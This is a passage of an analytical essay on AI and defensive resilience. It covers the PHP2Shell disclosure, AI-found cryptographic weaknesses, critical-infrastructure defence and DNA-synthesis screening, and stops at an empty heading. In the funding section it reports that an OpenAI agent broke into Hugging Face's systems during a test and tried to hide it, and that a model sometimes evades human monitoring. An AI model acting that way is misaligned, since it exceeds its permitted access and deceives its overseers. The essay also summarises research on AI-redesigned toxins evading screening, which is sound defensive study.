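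On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. Twelve days later one of its researchers reported a working attack that let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and OpenAI and the security company Wiz each later found further ways to exploit it. The two flaws involved became known as PHP2Shell.

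The AI-assisted audit showed that an attacker could exploit a weakness that was already known. Exploiting weaknesses is the ability in which Epoch AI had found the clearest jump in recent models. It is hard to say how much the models contributed, because Calif's researchers are themselves skilled. But the episode is bad news for any project whose maintainers have set aside old bugs as theoretical, since a better model may make some of them exploitable.

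The two reports of 11 August also support the idea behind Project Glasswing, that capable searchers tend to find the same flaws, but they are weaker evidence than they look because Calif was working within OpenAI's own programme.

### Ten weeks of secrecy

PHP's developers publish source code, which most website owners never touch. Volker Dusch, the Foundation's AI security engineer, told Barnes (2026) in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that a fix therefore has to pass through Linux distributions such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, then official ready-made server packages, then the packages that other companies build on those. PHP's team gave distributors the fix in advance and helped adapt it for versions that PHP no longer supports. It also worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare on rules to shield sites that would be slow to update. OpenAI and Wiz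 got in touch with the large cloud hosts where the team had no direct contacts.

Everybody in this chain had to keep quiet. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), which came out eight days after Calif's report, advises maintainers to announce only the date of a coming security release and never the component, symptom or versions involved. It warns that vague teasers "invite people to go looking". Each organisation that joins the chain prepares more servers for the release but could also leak the secret. If a hundred organisations each have an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that none of them does is about 37%.

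News of PHP's two flaws leaked shortly before the fix was due, when their reference numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes an anonymous post, screenshots and a short video that appeared and vanished the same day, followed by public confirmation from the security company watchTowr. PHP brought its release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes PHP's advance notice, which gave the date and the severity but no description of the flaws. Chainguard, which distributes ready-made software packages, then broke the agreement by publishing the fix more than six hours early.

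| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit | −12 |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw | 0 |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempted attack | 67 |
| 20 October | Details leak | 70 |
| 21 October | PHP publishes the fixes | 71 |
| 26 October | Attacks have succeeded on decoy servers, with no known breach of a real one | 76 |
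| 19 November | PHP has fixed seven more critical flaws | 100 |

The public emergency lasted days, but the fix came ten weeks after there was a working attack and about two years after the problem was first suspected. The team had most of those ten weeks because information about the flaw was restricted. By the end it was working around the clock and through weekends, which it could do because the Foundation was paying several people full time. In 2024, when there was no known attack and few people to work on the problem, nobody fixed it.

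The leak also spread bad advice. Daubois found that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details administrators needed to respond. Dusch checked several supposed demonstrations on social media and found that they worked only on a specially modified server.

### What a published fix gives away

Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, and the changed lines show where the flaw was and often what was wrong. This is easy with open-source software, and specialists can do it with compiled programs too. Dusch told Barnes that people can now turn a fix into an attack much faster. A release therefore makes the servers that install it safer while putting the others in more danger. Chainguard's early release protected its own customers for six hours while increasing the danger to everyone still waiting.

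Attackers often don't need a published fix to learn of a flaw. The data company VulnCheck counted 432 flaws first reported as exploited in the first half of 2025. Attackers had begun exploiting 32% of them on or before the day of public disclosure, up from 24% in 2024. These figures leave out most flaws, because they cover only those that attackers used, so they overstate the danger of a typical one. Defenders are much slower. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of exploited flaws in firewalls and similar equipment at the edge of company networks during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

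PHP2Shell followed the same pattern. Amazon saw the first attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix, according to a notice reproduced in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). A security company's much smaller set of decoy servers received its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix, according to *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026). Somebody had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Mass attempts began shortly after the release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

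The share of websites that installed the fix in the first day, week or month is hard to measure reliably, even though the scanning company Censys set up a public tracker with hourly data. Scanners detect only the version number that a server reports. The pseudonymous programmer sonic0002 (2026) points out in *PHP2Shell* that this number can mislead in both directions. A repaired server on Ubuntu 24.04, a common Linux system, still reports PHP 8.3.6 because Ubuntu adds the fix to the old version. A count of old version numbers therefore includes many safe servers. An administrator can also install the new version but forget to restart the web server, which then keeps running the old code.

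Administrators had similar trouble with their own machines. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had arrived. Whittaker wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026) that millions of websites and servers were still exposed nine days after the release.

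Some systems running PHP may stay exposed for good. The flaws go back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012, but Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that version 8.1 and everything older will get no official release with the fix. Volunteers and distributors have adapted the fix for some of the later unsupported versions. Security commentator Adrian Sanabria pointed out that PHP also runs in routers, storage devices and office equipment, and gave a 12-year-old home router as an example. He rated such devices low risk unless outsiders can reach them over the internet. That is sensible advice for the first week, but it is less reassuring for devices that may stay unpatched for ten years.

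### Why the mass attack did not come

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access, and some Japanese banks went offline. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by the next day Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but Sanabria had still seen no evidence of a breach at a real organisation.

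Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether this had been a real emergency or an overreaction. Whittaker, who admits expecting a wave of hacks, gives two reasons it did not come: the big hosts had the fix before attackers had the details, and the flaws were hard to exploit. The second reason probably mattered more in the first few days, because fast patching could not have protected the many servers that still lacked the fix. Sanabria noted that none of the publicly available attack programs seemed to work, while Calif and the security firm Trail of Bits had working ones and kept them private.

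That makes PHP2Shell a poor test of whether society can patch faster than attackers can attack. The response was impressive, but if the flaw had been easier to exploit, attackers would have found millions of servers still unrepaired. Closing a website was also reasonable for anyone who did not know on 21 October how hard the attack was. Staying online for a day to find out would do little harm if the attack proved difficult, but an operator could lose everything if it proved easy.

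The repair was also incomplete. Dusch had warned that the same mistake could appear in many places in PHP's code and that missing one would mean another release. On 23 October PHP disclosed a related flaw, and administrators had to rely on a changed setting until the November update (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That update covered seven critical flaws, including one caused by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell itself (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Administrators who had patched their systems in October had to patch them again four weeks later.

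Between 1 July and 21 October, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed flaws and went through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI tools help sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. Whittaker notes that reports to the Foundation are rising while its number of contributors stays about the same. The lack of people that slowed repairs under Glasswing is therefore a problem here too, although the PHP case suggests a paid team can move quickly once it knows which flaw matters most.

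### The encryption weaknesses announced on 5 December

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* gave the public few details. While testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before telling the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Quantum computers could one day break most of the public-key encryption now in use.

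Three days earlier, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for the government's most sensitive networks, had urged their operators to "immediately accelerate" the move to the post-quantum standards. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed after a US briefing that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The centre too saw no immediate threat. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, an encryption standard common in online finance.

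The British confirmation is valuable because the results are unpublished and outsiders cannot check them. But it does not show how serious the weaknesses are. A mathematical shortcut could count as "new and valid" whether it made an impossible calculation absurdly expensive or brought it within a government's budget.

### What it takes to replace a cryptographic standard

On the internet, public-key cryptography mainly lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret key, and lets one prove its identity with a digital signature. Both computers have to use the same method, so neither can switch alone. By contrast, the operator of a PHP server can install a fix without visitors to the website having to change anything.

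The US standards institute, NIST, asked cryptographers for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. An organisation that wants to adopt them has roughly four jobs:

1. *Inventory.* It has to find every place where it uses the old methods, including purchased software, old backups and equipment that nobody has opened in years. Most organisations have no such list.
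2. *New algorithms.* Suppliers have to add the new methods to operating systems, browsers, databases and security chips. The new signatures are also much larger. A common post-quantum signature takes 2,420 bytes, where a typical elliptic-curve signature takes 64, and some networks and small devices struggle with the difference.
3. *Certificates.* A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file signed by an authority that browsers trust. The authorities have to issue certificates with the new signatures, and browsers have to accept them, before websites can drop the old ones.
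4. *Devices that cannot change.* Some meters, cars, satellites and industrial controllers have their cryptography built into the hardware. Their owners have to replace them, isolate them or accept the risk.

The fourth job is especially awkward because owners can't safely use an update system to repair a weakness in that same system. A device checks the signature on a software update to confirm that it comes from the manufacturer. Anyone who learns to forge that signature can use the update system to install hostile software. Owners therefore have to change the system before the old signature fails. The NSA put software and firmware signing first in its own timetable.

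Governments drew up these timetables with quantum computers in mind:

| Authority | Published | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, for US national security systems | 2022, with later updates | New purchases to comply from January 2027; full transition by 2035 |
| NIST, for US federal standards (draft) | November 2024 | No use of RSA and elliptic-curve public-key methods after 2035, with weaker versions discouraged after 2030 |
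| UK National Cyber Security Centre | March 2025 | Inventory and plan by 2028; most important systems by 2031; everything by 2035 |
| European Union member states | June 2025 | First steps by the end of 2026; high-risk systems by the end of 2030; as much as feasible by 2035 |

By comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027, less than seven months after their announcement. Regardless of what the NSA urges, a national health service with thirty years of equipment probably can't switch as quickly as two technology companies with modern systems.

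An older case suggests how slow the rest may be. In 2005 Chinese researchers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a method computers use to check that nobody has altered a file. Another team carried out a practical attack in 2017. NIST has told US agencies to stop using SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after the theoretical attack was published.

### Withholding the methods to buy time

Anthropic and OpenAI are practising a narrow form of nonproliferation, restricting a piece of knowledge but not existing models. PHP's team kept its flaw secret for ten weeks for a similar purpose, but had to reveal it to repair it, because the fix pointed to the mistake. The post-quantum standards have been public since 2024 and reveal nothing about the new weaknesses, so everyone can install the repair without learning what those weaknesses are. The companies can therefore keep them secret for much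 longer without delaying the repair.

It has to last longer, because the work takes years. The mathematician Michele Mosca wrote down the condition for encryption in the context of quantum computers. Let *x* be the number of years that some information must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until an attacker can break it. The information is at risk if

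*x* + *y* > *z*.

The term *x* matters because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them later. A hospital that needs its records to stay private for ten years and finishes its migration in 2031 needs the old encryption to hold until about 2041. Withholding the methods increases *z* and faster migration reduces *y*, but nothing the hospital does next year will protect messages that somebody has already copied. Signatures are less exposed to this problem, because a forger who succeeds in 2035 cannot go back and impersonate a website in 2027.

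The weak point is how much the secrecy adds to *z*. Two companies separately found weaknesses while testing their models, and other developers are unlikely to be many years behind. The announcement itself may shorten the wait, because it alerted every capable intelligence agency and AI laboratory that there was something to find. The PHP Foundation advises maintainers to avoid such teasers. But the companies could hardly have stayed silent when they wanted thousands of organisations to spend money on moving faster.

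Withholding the names of the algorithms also causes problems. An organisation with a limited budget and a hundred systems to replace would have a harder time deciding which to replace first. Independent cryptographers cannot look for related weaknesses, or for cheap measures that might protect equipment that cannot be updated. These are good reasons to publish the names eventually, at least after the most important systems have moved to other algorithms.

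### HAWK and the value of finding a flaw early

The same kind of discovery in July 2026 required almost no repair work, because the flawed scheme, HAWK, was still only a candidate for a future US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Working with one researcher, Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved its key strength. According to Anthropic, the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in computing. Anthropic published the result on 28 July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, and HAWK's designers withdrew their candidate the next day.

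Nobody had to buy a new device, issue a certificate or switch off a website, because nobody was using HAWK. Anthropic could also publish the attack for other cryptographers to learn from. If the same flaw had been found ten years after adoption, the repair would have required all four jobs above and probably some secrecy. An automated attack on each serious candidate, at a hundred thousand dollars each, would cost far less than replacing a standard. It would make sense for NIST to require one before it approves a candidate.

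Experts had studied HAWK for two years without finding its weakness. The standards that NIST has already approved have had more scrutiny, and the December weaknesses do not affect them, but a later model might still find flaws in them. An organisation that spends ten years replacing one fixed method with another could then have to start again. Cryptographers therefore recommend crypto-agility, which means building systems so that their owners can change the algorithm without rebuilding everything around it.

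### Fast updates as a defence

Crypto-agility and quick patching fit the resilience agenda well because they protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. Unlike an email filter, they don't have to recognise the attack. Fast updating is a no-regret policy because a company that can update all its machines within a day has some protection against almost any software flaw, whoever finds it and with whatever tool.

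Some internet encryption has already changed quickly. By late October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare used post-quantum methods to agree on keys. A few browser makers and network companies had made the change through ordinary updates, and most users never noticed. In April 2025, the industry body that sets the rules for website certificates voted to cut their maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Replacing certificates by hand every few weeks is impractical, so websites will have to automate the job, which will also make it much easier to adopt a new kind of signature.

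Bitcoin, by contrast, relies on elliptic-curve signatures and has no company that can issue an update. Its users would have to agree on a new signature method and then move their coins to addresses that use it, which people who have lost their keys cannot do. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the December announcement, although nobody had said its signatures were among the weak algorithms.

Central control over updates also carries risk. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Operators therefore have good reason to test updates before installing them everywhere, and a hospital may need weeks to do this safely. Attackers can now use a published fix to develop an attack in less time than that. Suppliers can shorten the delay by sending updates to a small share of machines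 first and keeping a quick way to reverse them. Where this is still too slow, temporary measures such as Cloudflare's firewall rules can protect a system while its owner tests the update.

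## Whether power, water and hospital operators can defend themselves

Some hospitals take weeks to test a software update, but many operators of essential services have nobody to test one at all. A town's water department may run its pumps with decades-old controllers and may have nobody who works full time on computer security. The resilience agenda places a heavy burden on such organisations because it relies mainly on the targets of attacks to defend themselves.

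Power, water and hospital operators face two dangers from AI. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a 2024 workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, distinguishes attacks that people carry out with AI from failures and weaknesses in AI that operators have installed. A measure against one danger can make the other worse. For example, an AI tool that watches a water company's network for intruders makes attacks harder, but it's also one more thing that can fail.

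### Why operators struggle to use the defences they have

The computers that open valves, start pumps and switch circuits, called operational technology, are harder to update than office computers. A water plant runs day and night, so it may have to wait months for a planned shutdown before it can install a fix, and a faulty fix could stop the pumps. Owners also often expect a controller to last twenty years, which is longer than many manufacturers support its software.

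Hospitals also face a certification problem. A scanner contains a computer, but it is a medical device that a regulator has approved, so the manufacturer has to check that any software change leaves it safe. A hospital that installs an update on its own may lose the manufacturer's support. As a result, a hospital can know about a flaw and be unable to use a published fix. Disconnecting the scanner from the network would protect it, but doctors elsewhere in the building need the images.

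Operators have long lacked the budget, staff and time for cyber defence, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Hauptman, writing on the shortage of skilled staff in critical infrastructure, notes that services that can never stop put a very heavy workload on the people who run them. Brian Calkin of the non-profit Center for Internet Security told Cybersecurity Dive that AI has reduced the skill and time an attack requires, and that state and local governments are "among the most targeted and least resourced organizations in the country".

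A security specialist is expensive for a small utility. If one costs $120,000 a year and the utility serves 2,000 households, each household has to pay $60 a year for one person, who can't be on duty all the time. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most of them are small. In November 2024 the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that scans of 1,062 drinking water systems had found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them, which together served about 27 million people.

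Many operators also buy from the same suppliers. In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. US agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices of the same make, and said the cause was that they were connected to the internet with default passwords or none. The hackers needed no AI, and a model that could review old code would not have helped the town much, because the controller needed a new password.

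In March 2023 the EPA tried to make states check for such basic weaknesses by telling them to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry associations challenged the rule in court, partly over its cost, and the EPA withdrew it that October. Even a cheap no-regret policy can fail politically if small operators have to pay for it.

### A hospital system works through an attack

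In 2021, Ireland's public health service, the HSE, suffered one of the best-documented cyberattacks on hospitals. It began when an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to a phishing email. Eight weeks later, the attackers encrypted much of the HSE's data and demanded a ransom. A review for the HSE by the consultancy PwC shows what each stage of a defence requires.

| Stage | What a hospital needs | What happened in Ireland |
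|---|---|---|
| Detect the intrusion | Someone who reads alerts at all hours and can act on them | Antivirus software flagged the attackers' tools on 31 March, but it ran in a mode that did not block them |
| Isolate it | A map of the network and authority to disconnect parts of it | On 14 May the HSE shut down all its computer systems |
| Run by hand | Paper forms, printed contact lists and practised staff | Hospitals worked with pen and paper and cancelled many appointments |
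| Restore service | Clean backups and an agreed order for bringing systems back | The HSE took until 21 September to decrypt its servers, although the attackers handed over the key on 20 May |

The attack cost roughly €100 million. Only around 15 of the HSE's about 130,000 staff worked on cybersecurity, and more than 30,000 of its computers still ran Windows 7, which Microsoft had stopped supporting.

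An AI tool that read every alert could have helped a great deal at the first stage, because the HSE had the warning it needed six weeks before the damage and the tool might have prompted someone to act on it. AI would have helped much less with the old computers or the shortage of practised staff. Attackers can also use AI. If it lets them get from the first email to encryption in two days instead of eight weeks, a hospital will need someone with the authority to disconnect systems at night.

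Water and power companies may find detection even harder. In Littleton, Massachusetts, hackers whom the US government links to China spent more than 300 days inside the network of a small electricity and water utility. The utility learned of it from the FBI in November 2023. But water and power companies can find it easier than hospitals to run by hand, because their old equipment, though difficult to update, can often be worked without a computer. Staff in Aliquippa switched to manual control after an alarm, and the town kept its water. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours.

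### When the operator comes to depend on AI

That manual fallback could gradually disappear. In *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. They say AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with.

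If a bank's model fails, a customer may get an unnecessary fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility could cut off power or water. Pendleton and colleagues also describe a circular dependence in which infrastructure increasingly needs AI, and AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. For example, a blackout could cut a grid operator's connection to the remote model it relied on to restore power.

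They also expect AI to displace human labour, leaving fewer chances for a person to step in or reverse course. This may be their most serious warning, because a utility may not notice that it is losing the ability to operate manually. The Ukrainian crews knew which breakers to close. If a company lays off such workers because the software has worked well for five years, it can't rehire them during an outage.

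They advise federal and state governments and businesses to start now in applying established methods for introducing risky technology, while companies are still spending heavily on AI and before changes become too expensive. In a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI runs on, so that a failure in one component does not spread. A utility could begin more simply by turning off its AI tools for one shift a year to see what its staff can still do.

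The Carnegie paper seems to conflict with the "normal technology" thesis that adoption will be slow where mistakes can kill. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* likewise finds that AI is disrupting the usual cycle of planning, procurement, testing and gradual integration. But the risk depends on how operators use AI. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, lists uses that range from dashboards for control systems to real-time management of electricity load and, more recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions. An engineer can ignore a misleading dashboard but has less time to notice a mistake when software adjusts the load itself. Even if operators adopt AI slowly, safeguards could develop more slowly.

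Buying from two AI companies gives less protection than it appears to. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen found that apparently independent AI systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions, so they can fail together. If two services are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down at once 0.01% of the time. That rises to about 0.5% if half of each service's downtime comes from a data centre they share. Adding the second supplier then halves the risk of having no working service, when the buyer may have expected to cut it a hundredfold.

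A tool can suddenly fail or be withdrawn, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty update, which disrupted hospitals as well as airports, and with the withdrawal of Fable 5. A hospital using a model like Fable 5 to monitor its network would have needed a replacement that evening.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the US government to treat AI itself as critical infrastructure. ARI (2026) argues that existing rules do not manage risks across the whole sector and that the designation would improve coordination. The group wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian cyber agency, to lead the work, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). This would give CISA a major new responsibility at a difficult time for the agency.

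### How much money there is

CISA's staff fell from roughly 3,400 people to 2,400 during 2025. Its budget was about $3 billion that year, and the Trump administration proposed cutting nearly $500 million for 2026. In September 2025, CISA also ended its funding agreement with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns thousands of public bodies about threats and helps them during attacks. MS-ISAC now charges its members.

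Britain is spending more on cybersecurity but is struggling to fill the jobs. In January 2026 the government announced over £210 million to improve the security of public services. The year before, the National Audit Office had found that one in three cybersecurity jobs in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff. The National Cyber Security Centre handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had fewer than 150 staff and a regular budget below €30 million in 2025, although it mostly coordinates, and national agencies do much of the direct work. The figures aren't strictly comparable, but none of these bodies could place an expert at every waterworks.

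The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has promised far more, though not all of it for this purpose. It has committed $25 billion to two programmes, resilience and medical research, and has not announced the split, although Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, attributes the whole sum to resilience. In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across four programmes, including resilience. He named children, biosecurity and the safety of AI models as areas for early resilience work, but not cybersecurity.

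By June the OpenAI Foundation had added it. In the same announcement, the Foundation reported that it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. The grants are split across four areas and amount to about half of one percent of the $25 billion. The Foundation had not yet named the recipients, so it is unclear how much of the money, if any, will reach a hospital or a water company.

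OpenAI has separately committed $1 billion of its own. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published on 3 September 2026, offers subsidised access to the company's Daybreak cybersecurity models and products, plus training, technical support and partnerships. The company expects the models to help operators review old code, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes, according to *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* (Coker, 2026). The programme will begin in the United States with a pilot at MS-ISAC that combines the models with guided training and hands-on help for public bodies and water systems.

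The hands-on help may be more useful than the models. Glasswing's open-source maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, and a water department with one technician would be in a worse position. The billion dollars would come to only $20,000 per system even if it were spread over America's community water systems alone, and part of it would arrive as discounts on OpenAI's products.

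The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants for *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. The paper makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic cybersecurity, AI-assisted defence of industrial systems and resilience during disruption. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that operators should be able to see what is happening on their industrial networks before they add AI. He runs Dragos, which sells that kind of monitoring, but the 300 days in Littleton support his point.

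### Whether an AI company should fund the defence

OpenAI is offering to protect operators from a danger that its own products add to. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July and tried to hide what it had done. On the day of the pledge, OpenAI also launched a more capable model that it says sometimes tries to evade human monitoring. The Foundation is not a neutral donor, since much of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI.

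The best reply is that operators need help whoever pays. OpenAI expects attacks to spread as models around the world improve, so a water company that refused OpenAI's money would still face attackers using someone else's model. There is also a long tradition of making those who create a risk pay to reduce it. Few people would object to a chemical company paying for the fire brigade's equipment, and it would be odd to let AI companies keep the profits while ratepayers bought the defences.

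This is a good argument for taking the money, but it doesn't settle who should decide how to spend it. A company that contributes access to its models instead of money gains customers, and the operators come to depend on a supplier that can later raise its prices or withdraw the product. The OpenAI Foundation cites Underwriters Laboratories, the American body that tests electrical products, as a model of resilience. Fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned, paid for its early work. A levy on AI companies, distributed by an independent body, would be closer to that example than a discount is, especially if operators could spend the money on staff, spare controllers or a competitor's software.

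Pooled funding exists on a small scale. One example is the Common Good Cyber Fund, which the Internet Society describes as a multi-year initiative. It supports non-profits that maintain core internet services or protect people at high risk, such as journalists, but it does not pay for technicians at town waterworks.

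## Screening synthetic DNA orders and preparing for outbreaks

The targets of a biological attack would be ordinary people, who are less able to protect themselves than hospitals and utilities facing a cyberattack. Most of the defence therefore has to come before the attack, when the attacker tries to buy materials, or after it, when health authorities try to contain an outbreak.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that bioterrorists will find some use for language models, as people in most fields do. But they say bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already widely available online. They argue that existing defences, such as restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment, will also work against attackers who use AI. In their May 2026 essay, they write that besides information, an attacker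 needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how (practical skill acquired by doing laboratory work).

Past attacks partly support their view. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, who already had the materials, equipment and skill.

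Nobody can withhold know-how the way a company can refuse to sell DNA or a government can track equipment. If people can learn it from AI, prevention has to rely more on controls on materials and equipment.

### How suppliers screen an order

Biologists routinely order DNA online. They send a company the sequence they want, and the company builds the molecule and ships it within days. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes the checks that a careful supplier makes first. In outline:

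1. The supplier checks who the customer is, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose makes sense.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins.
3. If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews it. Many matches are harmless, since dangerous organisms share genes with safe ones.
4. The supplier fills the order, asks for more information or refuses.

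The software is supposed to establish with high confidence that an order is safe, but in practice, according to *Beyond sequence similarity*, it can only rule out known hazards and their close variants. The customer check is a separate safeguard that might stop a suspicious buyer whose sequence looks harmless, but it cannot replace sequence comparison.

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that government lists name dangerous agents but not the DNA sequences to look for. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, therefore built a shared database, and in 2025 it set up a separate body to agree on a common list.

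The consortium's members promise to screen orders, and have long estimated that they account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Some other suppliers do not screen at all. A promise to screen also does not guarantee that a supplier will catch a dangerous order. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the order.

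Benchtop synthesisers create another gap in screening because they print DNA in the customer's own laboratory. No outside company sees the sequence unless the manufacturer has built screening into the machine.

The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the second figure refers to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. Somebody who tried three suppliers at random would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that let the order through, and a 98% chance of being caught by at least one. Screening is therefore worth much more if suppliers report suspicious orders to the police than if they only refuse the sale. Sentinel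 Bio also wants to keep attackers from knowing which suppliers are lax.

### Microsoft's test of the screening software

In 2023 two Microsoft scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, began testing whether freely available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software would no longer recognise them. The results appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

The team started from 72 legally controlled proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin. It used AI tools to generate more than 70,000 DNA sequences coding for altered versions, according to *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025). The team ran these sequences through the software that DNA companies use to screen orders, but never made any of them in a laboratory.

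The software often flagged the natural toxins but missed many of the redesigned ones. One tool caught only about 23% of the variants, and detection fell to zero for some versions of ricin. The researchers then worked confidentially with suppliers and software makers for ten months on a fix, which they distributed to DNA companies worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

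After most of the software makers had upgraded, the tools caught an average of 72% of all variants. Many of those variants would probably not have worked as toxins. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that average detection was 97% among the variants they judged more likely to keep their function. The earlier 23% is for a single tool and these figures are averages, so comparing them shows a large improvement but doesn't measure it exactly.

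The repaired screening software still missed about 3% of the more plausible variants. Software can generate variants by the thousand, so that share is not negligible, but it is unclear whether any of the missed variants would have worked. A separate laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to produce a working protein that evades the repaired software.

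The same team later tested whether the repaired tools could recognise redesigned sequences from short fragments. Two of the four tools did so reliably without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. But Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, warn that better design tools could defeat any software that relies on resemblance to known hazards. Researchers have started developing software that predicts what a sequence does, but none is ready for use. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* adds that a harmful sequence need not come from any known pathogen.

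This episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor's policy more than their wording. Screening still works against an attacker with AI, but for a time it worked much less well than the companies using it believed. It recovered because a rich company looked for the flaw and then persuaded competing suppliers to help fix it. Horvitz imagines regular updates to screening software, like those for Windows. Somebody would have to keep testing the software and paying for the repairs, and until November 2026 nobody in the United States was officially responsible for that.

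### Where the law stands

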